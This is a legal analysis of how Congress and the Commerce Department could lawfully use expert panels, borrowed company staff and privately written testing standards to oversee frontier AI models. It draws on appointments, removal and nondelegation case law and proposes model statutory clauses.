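Panel members would also lack valid appointments if a statute gave each of the four largest developers one seat and let the company choose who sat in it. Calling the arrangement a loan of staff would do little to fix this. The Secretary could still appoint the same four engineers, provided that the choice was really his.

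The Secretary also cannot delegate these appointments to his staff. He may delegate most of his functions, but the *Braidwood* majority said delegation "is not an option" where the Constitution requires him to act personally, as it does in appointing officers. Subordinates can still select candidates for his approval. In *United States v. Hartwell* (1867), an assistant treasurer in Boston appointed clerks with the approval of the Secretary of the Treasury, and the Court treated the clerks as the Secretary's appointees. In *United States v. Smith* (1888), a customs collector hired clerks under a law that did not require the Secretary's approval, and the Court held that the Secretary had not appointed them. The director of CAISI could therefore interview candidates and propose a full slate, as long as the Secretary of Commerce approves each name.

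*Hartwell* also bears on lists of nominees. The assistant treasurer could block the Secretary's preferred candidate by refusing to propose that person, and the arrangement was still valid. But the assistant treasurer worked for the Secretary, and an industry association does not. The Congressional Research Service reads the cases as suggesting that outside parties may help with vetting and selection if the appointing official makes the final decision. A list that the Secretary may ignore is therefore safe. A statute that made him choose from three names supplied by AI companies would be open to serious challenge, and a list with one name would be an appointment by the companies.

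Congress has more room to set qualifications. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress may prescribe "reasonable and relevant qualifications" for an office, so it could require experience in testing AI systems or exclude people who own shares in a developer. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court warned that qualifications must not narrow the choice so far that Congress is in effect picking the officer. This limit matters for frontier AI because the field is small. A requirement of five years' work in computer security leaves thousands of candidates, but a requirement that members have run a safety team at a "very large" developer, as the FRONTIER Act uses that term, might leave a few dozen people, most of them still working for the companies.

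### Fixed terms after Trump v. Slaughter

Drafters have often tried to protect expert boards from politics by giving members long terms and allowing dismissal only for misconduct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court removed most of that protection. The Federal Trade Commission's five members served seven-year terms, and the President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Rebecca Slaughter sued after President Trump dismissed her and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's two Democrats, in March 2025, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

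On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the President must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises his executive power. In Roberts's account, executive power includes making binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing on behalf of the United States. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the same job protection for the same commission. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissented.

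Congress can still set a fixed term for a seat on an AI panel, but the term now sets only when the appointment expires and does not guarantee that the member will serve until then. Roberts cited James Madison's 1789 proposal that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve for a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Staggered terms would still bring in new members regularly, but they would not stop a new administration from replacing all nine members in its first week.

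The ruling's effect on inferior officers is less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not explicitly address them. The Court had twice, almost a century apart, let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. By the time of *Slaughter*, it described this exception as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A panel that decides which AI models may be sold does not fit that description well. Supporters of removal protection could point to the patent judges, who have it and are still inferior officers. A protected panel would probably pass the *Edmond* test if the Secretary could review its decisions, but it might still fail under the separate rule on removal. It is also unsettled whether the President could directly dismiss an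 inferior officer when the law gives the appointment to a department head.

An AI board is unlikely to qualify for the exception the Court made for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. Frontier AI has no comparable institution in its past. Just Security points out that the three dissenters in *Slaughter* supported the *Cook* result on the much broader ground that Congress may set the terms for holding the offices it creates. That argument would cover an AI board, but only three justices supported it.

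In a concurrence, Justice Gorsuch questioned the idea of insulated experts, writing that policymaking "almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values", even when technical experts do it. An AI panel would constantly face such tradeoffs. Experts can estimate how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, but how much risk to accept from a useful product is partly a political choice.

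If Congress includes job protection anyway, courts could strike down more than the protection. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, argues that some agencies might be invalidated entirely if Congress would not have created them without independent leaders. The Court has usually struck out the removal clause and kept the rest of the statute, and Roberts described that practice without having to apply it. Congress can avoid the problem by leaving the protection out of a new AI statute.

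Congress has other ways to make experts hard to ignore. The Congressional Research Service lists procedural rules, quorums, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation. For an AI panel, the most useful might be a rule that the Secretary can overrule the experts only if he publishes their findings and his reasons for rejecting them. Quorum and supermajority rules are riskier because a few vacancies or a minority of members could stop the panel from acting.

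### A model clause for the Commerce Department

The clause below is for a panel that votes on whether a developer may release a frontier model. It assumes that Congress wants most of the experts' decisions to stand and the Secretary of Commerce to be accountable for all of them.

> (a) There is in the Department of Commerce a Frontier AI Review Panel of nine members.

This line creates the offices by statute, so nobody can argue that the members' posts were not established by law. It also places the panel inside the department. In *Braidwood*, the Justices disagreed about whether the Task Force was part of the Public Health Service, and much of the Secretary's authority depended on the answer.

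> (b) The Secretary of Commerce shall appoint each member and may not delegate this power.

The Constitution already forbids this delegation, but the explicit ban is useful because staff may never have read the case law. Without it, the department might let the director of CAISI or an under secretary sign the letters.

> (c) Each member must have substantial experience in testing, securing or studying AI systems. Any person may suggest candidates, but the Secretary may appoint a qualified person whom nobody has suggested.

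Under the second sentence, companies can propose their best people without controlling the choice. The word "studying" makes academics eligible too, so the Secretary can choose from more than the companies' own employees.

> (d) A member serves a three-year term and may work no more than 130 days in any year. The Secretary may remove a member at any time for any reason.

The 130-day limit lets members serve as special government employees and keep their other work. The second sentence isn't strictly necessary, because a department head who appoints members can also remove them when the statute doesn't address removal. It is included because lawyers spent years arguing over what Congress meant by "independent". However, good candidates may hesitate to take a seat they could lose over one unpopular vote.

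> (e) The Secretary supervises the Panel but may not try to influence its vote on a particular model before it has voted.

This line is modeled on the rule that protected the Coast Guard judges in *Edmond*. The experts make the first decision independently. The Secretary may then disagree, and may even dismiss an expert for a bad decision.

> (f) The Panel shall send each decision, including a refusal, to the Secretary with its reasons. The decision takes effect after 30 days unless the Secretary changes it, reverses it or extends the period. The Secretary may approve it sooner.

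*Arthrex* requires that the Secretary be able to review decisions, but he does not have to review every one, so the clause can let a decision take effect when he does nothing. That would be a mistake if the members were only employees, but they hold valid appointments as officers. The clause's weak point is its 30-day review period. The Task Force's decisions do not take effect for at least a year, and no court has said how short the wait may be. A Secretary who received 300 pages of technical findings could reasonably object that 30 days was too short, so the clause lets him extend the period. A more cautious clause would delay every decision until the Secretary signed it, but companies would then sometimes wait on a busy official with no fixed date for an answer.

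> (g) Until a decision takes effect, only the Secretary may order a developer to hold back a model.

A review period would be of little use if a developer could release a dangerous model before the period ended. The panel cannot itself block a release in the meantime, because an immediate order from the experts would bind the company before any superior could review it.

> (h) A decision that takes effect is the Secretary's decision. The Secretary shall publish the reasons for changing or reversing any decision of the Panel.

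In *Arthrex*, the Court contrasted the patent judges' unreviewable rulings with the usual arrangement, in which a panel of experts decides impartially and a politically accountable officer then openly takes responsibility. The first sentence of this line prevents a Secretary from blaming the experts for a decision he had 30 days to stop. The second requires him to explain why if he clears a model they wanted to block.

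## Using advisers and company staff without giving them the decision

The safest arrangement is for the experts only to advise and for an official with a valid appointment to decide. A company that wants to overturn the result must then attack the official's decision, and the experts' status matters much less. The official can ignore the experts, but Congress has partly offset this drawback by requiring some officials to ask for advice, publish it and respond to it.

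### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 because many advisory committees seemed duplicative, inefficient and poorly supervised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. About 1,000 such committees exist in any given year, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a summary by the Administrative Conference of the United States.

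The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers any group that an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee. A CAISI panel that included professors or company engineers would almost certainly fall under it. The Act does not cover staff asking several experts for their individual opinions. It also exempts committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. The Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the White House AI task force, can exempt a committee that advises his office if he determines that national security concerns prevent it from complying.

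Under 5 U.S.C. § 1008, *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees*, a new committee can be created if a statute or the President specifically authorizes it. An agency head can also create one by formally determining that it would serve the public interest, after consulting the General Services Administration and publishing a notice. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore set up an AI panel without waiting for Congress. Before the panel met, the department would have to file a charter stating the panel's purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The panel would normally end after two years unless the department renewed it.

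An advisory committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the work the committee does. The agency must also keep the appointing official and special interests from influencing the advice inappropriately. These requirements don't bar company employees, but a panel of engineers from the four largest developers would be easy to challenge in court, since smaller developers, independent security researchers and the people exposed to the risks would not be represented.

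Meetings are open to the public by default. The agency announces them in the Federal Register, outsiders can submit statements, and the minutes and working papers are generally available. A federal employee approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can end it. An AI panel would often discuss classified tests or trade secrets, and the agency head can close those parts by giving written reasons.

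For constitutional purposes, the most important rule in the Federal Advisory Committee Act (5 U.S.C. chapter 10) is that agencies must use committees "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or Presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The Act's findings add that the responsible official or agency should decide every matter a committee considers. A Presidential directive letting an AI oversight panel make decisions would satisfy the Act, but the panel's members would then exercise an officer's power, and only a statute can let a department head appoint officers.

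Breaking the Act can also undermine agency actions based on the advice. In 2019 a federal court in Montana barred the Interior Department from relying on the work of an improperly formed committee. A Commerce Department order based mainly on the report of a panel that violated the Act would risk the same remedy.

### Reactor and drug panels

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is probably the best American model for an AI panel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints up to 15 members to four-year terms, and most work part-time. The committee reviews applications to build and operate nuclear power plants, and its reports become part of the public record of each application. The commission must obtain this review but doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

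In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards doubted that anyone knew enough to run a planned reactor near Detroit without danger to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, granted the construction permit anyway and did not publish the committee's report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to report publicly. A statutory role is also harder to take away. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to cut the committee's staff and functions, but only to the minimum needed to meet its statutory obligations.

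The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses panels more selectively. Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, it must either refer the drug to a panel or explain why it did not. A drug panel includes a representative of manufacturers, who must come from a company that the matter does not directly affect. By FDA practice, this representative does not vote. An AI panel could do the same, hearing from working engineers without letting them vote on a competitor's model.

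After a drug panel makes its recommendation, the responsible FDA official has 90 days to announce a decision or explain why there is none yet. The official may disagree with the panel but must document the reasons for any final decision. In November 2020, ten of eleven panel members said that a trial of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab could not count as primary evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 by a faster route that it had not asked the panel about. Three members resigned in protest, but the panel had clearly not exercised the government's power.

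### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Its outside experts vote in public, and the CDC Director adopts, modifies or rejects the result. The committee's role goes beyond ordinary advice because Congress has attached legal consequences to its work in several statutes, as Judge Murphy (2026) explained in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

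Private insurers must cover, at no cost to the patient, any vaccine for which a committee recommendation is "in effect". Some Medicaid and veterans' benefits also depend on the committee's recommendations. Under the Vaccines for Children program, which serves low-income children among others, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must buy vaccines according to a list "established" by the committee.

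For private insurance, a committee recommendation takes effect under a regulation only after the CDC Director adopts it. The statute for the children's program has no such step, and the committee votes separately for that program. Read literally, the statute lets the committee determine what the government buys. Murphy did not decide whether the Director may do anything other than adopt a recommendation. If a court held that no official could refuse the children's list, the members would look like officers. The Secretary appoints them personally, which would help the government, but he does so under a statute about advisory committees, and a court might doubt that it lets him appoint officers.

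On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee, and he announced the first replacements two days later. The new committee weakened the recommendations on COVID vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns. In January 2026 the acting CDC Director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without consulting the committee on most of the changes. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, challenging the new members and the new schedule.

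On March 16, 2026, Murphy suspended O'Neill's changes, the new committee's votes and thirteen appointments. He reasoned that the statutes naming the committee would make little sense if the Director could change the schedule without involving it at all, so the Director had to at least consider its recommendations. This suggests that Congress can require an AI official to wait for expert advice without requiring him to follow it.

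Murphy also found that the new membership probably violated the Act's balance rule. Only six of the fifteen members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. Kennedy's department selected the members in less than four months, when selection had historically taken about two years, and did not follow the committee's own plan for balanced membership. The ruling is preliminary, and Murphy acknowledged that whether the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm was a close call.

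Neither side wanted the court to treat the committee as a decision-maker. Murphy had asked whether the committee fell outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act under *Braidwood*, where the Supreme Court wrote that the preventive services Task Force stopped being an advisory committee once its recommendations became binding. The plaintiffs said no, since their claim about balance depended on the Act. For the government, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that the votes bind no one until the Director adopts them, so the plaintiffs could not sue over the appointments. Given the Supreme Court's remark, an AI oversight panel may lose the Act's guarantees of balance and openness when it gains binding power, so Congress should write those guarantees into the panel's own statute.

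The government appealed only the block on the thirteen appointees. Woodward and Zorn warned that the order provided "a template for judicial credentialing" of advisory committees across the government. At the argument on October 6, 2026, Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By then the committee had canceled two meetings and had not met since Murphy's order.

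If a statute lets the Secretary of Commerce act against a dangerous model only after a panel reports, a lawsuit over the panel's members could similarly prevent him from acting. The statute could avoid this by letting him act without the report if the panel misses a fixed deadline.

### Legal routes for company staff

If a company lends an engineer to CAISI for a year and keeps paying her, the loan needs its own legal basis. Agencies generally may not accept free services unless a law allows it, and an ethics statute restricts outside pay for government work. The legal basis also helps determine what she may do.

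Private contractors may not do "inherently governmental" work, which federal law defines as work "so intimately related to the public interest" that government employees must do it. Such work includes using discretion to apply federal authority and making value judgments in decisions for the government. The procurement rules list examples such as setting agency policy, directing federal employees and approving licenses.

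The test for inherently governmental work is separate from the test for who is an officer. Choosing which models to examine first is probably inherently governmental, so a contractor should not do it, but an ordinary federal employee can if a superior controls the program.

| Route | Who can use it | Work the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centers and some nonprofits | The agency's regular work, under federal supervision |
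| Defense Department talent exchange | Company employees, whom the company goes on paying | Technical work, plus inherently governmental work if the Secretary of Defense requests it in writing |
| Cooperative research agreement | Staff of a company that signs an agreement with a federal laboratory | Joint research and testing |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Individual specialists, including company employees | Advice and specialist projects, but no final policy decisions or place in the chain of approval |
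| US Tech Force | Technologists who join the government, including some on leave from partner companies | The same work as other federal employees |
| Contract | Companies and their staff | Testing, analysis and drafting, but nothing inherently governmental |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the best-known way to borrow outside staff, but it excludes for-profit companies. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. CAISI could use the Act to borrow a computer scientist from a university or from a nonprofit that offers research or advisory services to governments. A developer could not get around the exclusion by briefly placing its engineer at a nonprofit, because outside participants must first have worked in a career position at the eligible organization for at least 90 days.

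Congress created a government-wide exchange for information technology staff in 2002, but new assignments under it had to begin by 2007. The Defense Department has its own exchange. This matters for AI because the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the President's June order. An engineer on loan from an AI company could help design the agency's cyber tests. But the exchange law bars her from seeing nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to her employer, which would almost certainly include test results for a competitor's unreleased model. The exchange therefore suits work on general methods much better than work on particular models.

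CAISI can also use cooperative research agreements because it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose laboratories can sign them. Under such an agreement, a company can contribute staff, money and equipment. Its staff can work beside federal testers, but the agreement gives them no authority over other companies.

The US Tech Force hires people as federal employees, so they can do inherently governmental work, but they can't issue orders that only an officer may issue. When the Office of Personnel Management announced the program in December 2025, it planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers, for two-year terms. Partner companies, including OpenAI and Google, could also nominate experienced staff, who would take leave from their jobs. If someone on leave handles a competitor's model, her expected return to her company raises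 a question of fairness.

When an agency uses contractors, its own ability to evaluate their work matters most. A testing firm may recommend failing a model if federal staff can check the firm's methods and reach a different conclusion. If nobody at CAISI understands the tests well enough to do that, the firm is in effect making the government's decision, whatever the contract calls it. Congress can change the procurement rules and give a private firm a larger role, but the private nondelegation doctrine would still apply.

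### When advice has become a decision

An official who has the final decision on paper may not have it in practice. The clearest warning sign is that the experts' view has automatic legal effect, as the Task Force's grades do. This effect is easy to miss when it comes from a separate statute. For example, an AI panel could acquire binding power if Congress barred federal agencies from buying any model the panel rated unsafe, even if the panel's own statute called its ratings advice.

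A second sign is that the official lacks the power or the time to refuse. The Secretary cannot refuse the panel's findings if the law says he "shall adopt" them, and he has little practical chance to refuse if it gives him two days to study a technical report. He also needs to see the test results behind the panel's conclusion.

Missing reasons are weaker evidence that the experts made the decision. Courts normally presume that officials have considered the decisions they sign, so a one-line approval is not enough to prove it. But a company could point to a file in which every order repeats the panel's wording and nothing shows that the Secretary weighed the evidence. Unexplained decisions are also vulnerable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act, because government lawyers cannot defend them in court with reasons the agency never gave. Murphy relied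 on this rule when he found no explanation for bypassing the vaccine committee.

The simplest protection is for the deciding official to write a short memo for each order. The memo should state what the experts or borrowed staff recommended, any disagreement among them, and why the official accepted or rejected the recommendation. An occasional well-reasoned rejection is useful evidence that the official exercises independent judgment.

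### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act also separates expert advice from enforcement. Under the Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission then decides whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to reduce the risk. It may also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the panel cannot restrict a model or fine its provider.

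The rules differ most sharply from American practice on who may serve. Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an engineer on leave from a developer would find it very hard to qualify. American advisory committees can include such people if the membership is balanced and the ethics rules allow it. These committees can therefore draw on more recent experience inside the labs, but they have more conflicts of interest to manage.

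## Adopting standards written by private groups

An agency that lacks experts can also adopt technical rules written outside government. The Commerce Department could take its test methods for frontier models from a private standards group in which company engineers do most of the drafting. The engineers would hold no federal post, so a challenger would probably rely on the private nondelegation doctrine instead of the Appointments Clause. Under that doctrine, a rule's validity depends mostly on whether a government agency decides what the binding text says.

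### The two coal cases

The coal law of 1935 let private majorities set labor terms for other producers and miners. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's annual tonnage agreed with more than half of the mine workers, they could fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities could fix minimum wages within a district. Producers who refused to accept the industry code faced an excise tax that worked as a penalty, and the federal government would not buy their coal.

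In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court majority held that those two pressures made the scheme compulsory, whatever the statute called it. The majority called the scheme's grant of power over competitors delegation "in its most obnoxious form" and held that it violated the Due Process Clause. Congress should expect courts to treat a "voluntary" AI testing standard as compulsory too if it taxes the developers who ignore it.

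Congress tried again in 1937, with the price-setting law that the Court upheld in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. About twenty district boards of producers drew up minimum prices using standards in the statute, such as the average cost of producing a ton, and a federal commission had final review. Sunshine Anthracite, an Arkansas mining company that had not joined the code and faced a 19.5% tax on its sales, argued that Congress had handed lawmaking to the industry. Justice Douglas rejected this argument in a few sentences in 1940. The boards "function subordinately to the Commission", he wrote, and the commission determines the prices.

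The producers on those boards had as much money at stake as the producers of 1936, but the figures they proposed had no legal force until a public body adopted them. On this reasoning, a committee full of developers' employees may draft an AI standard if an agency is free to rewrite the draft.

### What the FCC's private administrator did

The Supreme Court's most recent decision on the subject, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' total projected revenue, and every carrier owes that share of its own revenue. The share was 25.2% in the first quarter of 2022.

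A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, calculates both numbers. It adds up the revenue that carriers report. Expenses take more judgment because the company must estimate what each subsidy program will cost, but FCC rules determine who qualifies and how to calculate the subsidies. The company submits its expense estimate at least 60 days before the quarter begins and its revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the figures, revises them if necessary and publishes the resulting percentage. It then has 14 days to make further changes before the percentage is "deemed approved" under its regulations.

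The FCC also controls the company in ways that few standards groups would accept. It appoints the board, approves the budget, and bars the company from making policy. When a rule is unclear, the company must ask the FCC what it means. Anyone who objects to an action the company took can ask the FCC to review it afresh.

The challengers, led by the group Consumers' Research, argued that the words "deemed approved" let a private company's projections become law without any formal decision. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, answered that the FCC made its decision earlier, when it reviewed the projections and published the percentage, and that the 14 days only gave it a last chance to reconsider.

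The challengers also argued that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the company's work. Kagan replied that the projections could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given", and that this was enough. She doubted that a low rejection rate proves much. It might mean that the FCC isn't paying attention, but former commissioners told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before filing them, so any disagreement may happen in private. There may also be little to dispute because the rules define the task so closely.

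A thinly staffed AI regulator would find that passage very useful. A company could not get a testing rule struck down on this ground just by showing that the Secretary of Commerce had accepted the last twenty drafts without changes. It could still use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an adoption that came without reasons.

The answer about the 14 days does not cover a system in which a private group files a text that becomes binding if no official reacts. The model clause for a Commerce Department panel can rely on 30 days of silence only because the panel's members are validly appointed officers. A standards group has no such authority of its own, so a drafter should require an official to approve the text.

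The appeals court had struck down the FCC's system on a different theory, that Congress's broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional in combination, even if each was valid alone. The Supreme Court rejected this. The ordinary nondelegation doctrine concerns whether Congress gave an agency enough guidance, and the private nondelegation doctrine concerns whether people outside government are governing. A developer challenging an AI statute would therefore have to win under one doctrine alone, and could not combine a weak argument about vague goals with a weak argument about private drafting.

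### Horseracing and the power to rewrite rules

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA) shows what happens when an agency has too little power to reject a private group's rules. The Act put a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national doping, medication and racetrack safety rules for thoroughbred racing. The Authority drafts each rule and sends it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it. No rule takes effect without the FTC's approval. The Authority also enforces the rules, and appeals courts still disagree about whether that part of the Act is constitutional.

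On paper, that resembles the coal boards, but the original Act said that the FTC "shall approve" any proposal consistent with the Act and with rules already approved. The FTC conceded that this did not let it review the Authority's policy choices. When people objected to the Authority's rules on which horseshoes were allowed in races, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's views.

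In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA) unconstitutional because it gave "a private entity the last word". Congress had modeled HISA on the Maloney Act, which governs the SEC's oversight of FINRA, but had left out the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules itself. Congress quickly added a version of that power, and the FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the private Authority's rules, including to further the Act's aims. By January 3, 2023 the FTC had announced that it could make its own policy choices.

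The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended Act in *Oklahoma v. United States* (March 2023). It described the Authority as the "primary rule-maker" under the original law and concluded that the amendment had given that position to the FTC. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2024. The Supreme Court later told both courts to reconsider in light of the FCC case, and both reached the same conclusion about the rules. Judge Duncan's opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) gives the fullest account of why the amendment worked.

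The horse owners' associations argued that the Authority was still in charge because it wrote every first draft and the FTC had to approve any draft that was "consistent" with existing rules. Duncan replied that private drafting had never been the problem. The FTC now controls what the existing rules say, so it can apply its own policy views when it checks whether a draft is consistent with them.

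They also argued that because the FTC can modify only rules that the Authority has already issued, racetracks might have to obey a bad rule until the FTC finishes replacing it. Duncan thought that the FTC could avoid this by postponing the dates on which new rules take effect. In any case, he noted, the associations had brought a facial challenge, meaning a claim that the law is invalid in all its applications, and an occasional delay does not prove that. Someone who actually had to obey a bad rule during such a delay could still sue.

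Texas added that the FTC neither appoints the Authority's board nor approves its budget, whereas the FCC does both for its administrator. Duncan found that this mattered much less than the FTC's final say over the content of every rule. For AI, this is probably the most useful point in the opinion, because it means an agency can rely on an independent standards group without running it.

Supporters of a FINRA for AI should therefore propose giving the supervising agency the same powers over industry rules that the SEC has over FINRA's, including the power to rewrite them. A bill that required the agency to approve any industry standard "consistent with this Act" would repeat the mistake Congress had to correct in HISA.

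### Fixed editions and future editions

A statute or regulation can make an outside document binding by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If the government names a dated edition, the private authors have no further power over anyone. Congress or an official has read that edition and made it law, and later revisions have no legal effect until someone in government adopts them.

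The Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement long before the coal cases. An 1893 railroad safety law gave the American Railway Association, a private body, 90 days to choose a standard height for the drawbars that couple freight cars. The association chose 34½ inches above the rails on standard-gauge track and allowed drawbars on loaded cars to sit up to three inches lower. George Taylor, a brakeman, was later crushed between two cars while coupling them, and his family's claim relied on the standard. The railroad argued that Congress had unlawfully delegated its power, but the Court rejected that argument in a few lines in 1908.

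The drawbar law was looser in one way than anything courts approved in later cases, because the federal commission had to announce the height the association chose and could not reject it. But the association chose the height only once, and the commission would have chosen it if the association had missed its deadline. The case gives good support for letting a private group make a single technical choice, and much less for letting one keep changing what the law requires.

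A law that requires companies to follow "the current edition" of a standard is riskier, because it also binds them to editions not yet written. The leading dispute about this came from health insurance, where federal law requires states' contracts with managed care companies to be "actuarially sound". Texas objected that private actuarial bodies were setting the standards for soundness. The Fifth Circuit avoided the constitutional question in 2021. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed that the case was poorly suited to Supreme Court review but wrote that the Court should clarify the doctrine in a future case.

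Agencies have less room than Congress to adopt private standards. Under the Office of the Federal Register's rules, an agency that incorporates a publication adopts only the approved edition, not later revisions. The publication must also be reasonably available to the people it affects, which is awkward for AI testing because developers who can read the test questions in advance can train their models on them. An agency could adopt and publish the testing method, such as the types of task and how to score them, and keep the questions confidential.

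### A testing standard that changes every quarter

Suppose a consortium of developers, universities and security firms publishes a standard for measuring how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. It revises the standard every three months because models and attack tools change quickly. Congress wants all developers of frontier models to use the standard, and could write the requirement in several ways.

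| What the law requires | Effect of a new edition | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the January 2027 edition | None until the government adopts it | Very low, but the tests soon go out of date |
| Follow the current edition | It binds developers at once | High, because no official decides on the change |
| Follow each new edition unless the Secretary of Commerce objects in time | It binds developers if the Secretary does nothing | Unsettled, because silence may not count as a decision |
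| Follow each new edition once the Secretary adopts it, with or without changes | The old edition applies until the Secretary acts | Low |

The last version is the best choice, and the FCC's calendar shows an agency can keep to such a schedule. For a quarter that starts on April 1, the consortium would file its draft by January 31, with a list of changes and the reason for each. CAISI would publish the draft for comment and check it. The Secretary would announce a decision by mid-March, leaving two weeks for corrections. Ordinary rulemaking usually takes much longer than two months, so Congress should write the short timetable into the statute.

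> A revision of the testing standard has no legal effect until the Secretary adopts it. The Secretary may reject or change a revision for any reason consistent with this Act, including a disagreement about policy. Until the Secretary acts, the most recently adopted edition applies.

The second sentence avoids the original defect in HISA. The Secretary's power to refuse a draft at the start also matters. The FTC's power to rewrite a rule later works tolerably well for rules about horseshoes, but if the Secretary needed a year to replace a bad edition, the consortium would already have revised the text several times.

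The FCC case is a better guide to the timetable than to the content, because its administrator may not make policy, whereas a test standard contains many choices that look technical but determine who has to do what. For example, a Commerce Department rule might require extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in the standard. A model that succeeds on each task 5% of the time with a single attempt would be well below the limit. If the next edition allows ten attempts per task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of failing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the same model would complete about 40% of the tasks. Its developer would have a new legal duty, although the 20% limit had not changed.

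Ten attempts may well be the better test, since a real attacker would not stop after one. But someone accountable has to make that choice, and they will only notice it if the draft explains its effects. The statute could require the consortium to report how several existing models score under the old and new editions. CAISI could rerun part of that comparison itself. It would need a few capable government testers to do so, but far fewer than it would need to write the whole standard.

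The Secretary's own regulations, rather than the quarterly updates, should specify which dangers the tests cover, what score triggers a duty and what the duty is. The consortium would update the tasks and methods within those limits, much as the FCC's administrator estimates costs within the FCC's rules. A developer could still object to a particular edition, but would have trouble arguing that the consortium was running the program.

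Waiting for approval is a problem when a test breaks mid-quarter, for example because its questions leak. The Secretary should be able to suspend the affected part immediately. A suspension removes a duty instead of adding one, and the Secretary, not the consortium, would order it.

### Volokh's case against the doctrine

The law professor Alexander Volokh argues in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2023) that judges have merged several constitutional rules into one that does not exist. He divides the rules into three kinds. Limits on whether Congress may give power away come mainly from Article I, limits on who may hold it come mainly from the Appointments Clause, and limits on using it unfairly come mainly from the Due Process Clause.

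Volokh says that none of these rules depends on whether the recipient is private. Article I requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power, and he finds that the Supreme Court has never used that rule to strike down a private delegation and has upheld at least four. Congress can provide for a proper appointment if a private person's role amounts to a continuing federal office, and can change how the person is paid if they profit from the decisions. Volokh adds that public officials can fail the same tests, as judges do when their pay comes from the fines they impose.

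*Carter Coal* fits this account quite well, since the majority spoke of due process and competitors regulating one another. A 2017 post on the law blog Balkinization, *a modest revision of accepted wisdom*, also reads the delegation ruling as based on due process, not the separation of powers. *Adkins* is harder to explain this way, because the self-interested producers were still involved and only the commission's control was new. One could answer that a neutral decision-maker also cures the unfairness, so the two explanations lead to the same result.

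Justices Alito and Thomas had already taken the opposite view in separate opinions in a 2015 case about Amtrak. They argued that the Constitution gives legislative, executive and judicial power only to the three branches, so a private party can never hold federal regulatory power. Volokh responds that properly appointing a private person would generally make them part of the executive branch, which would meet the objection.

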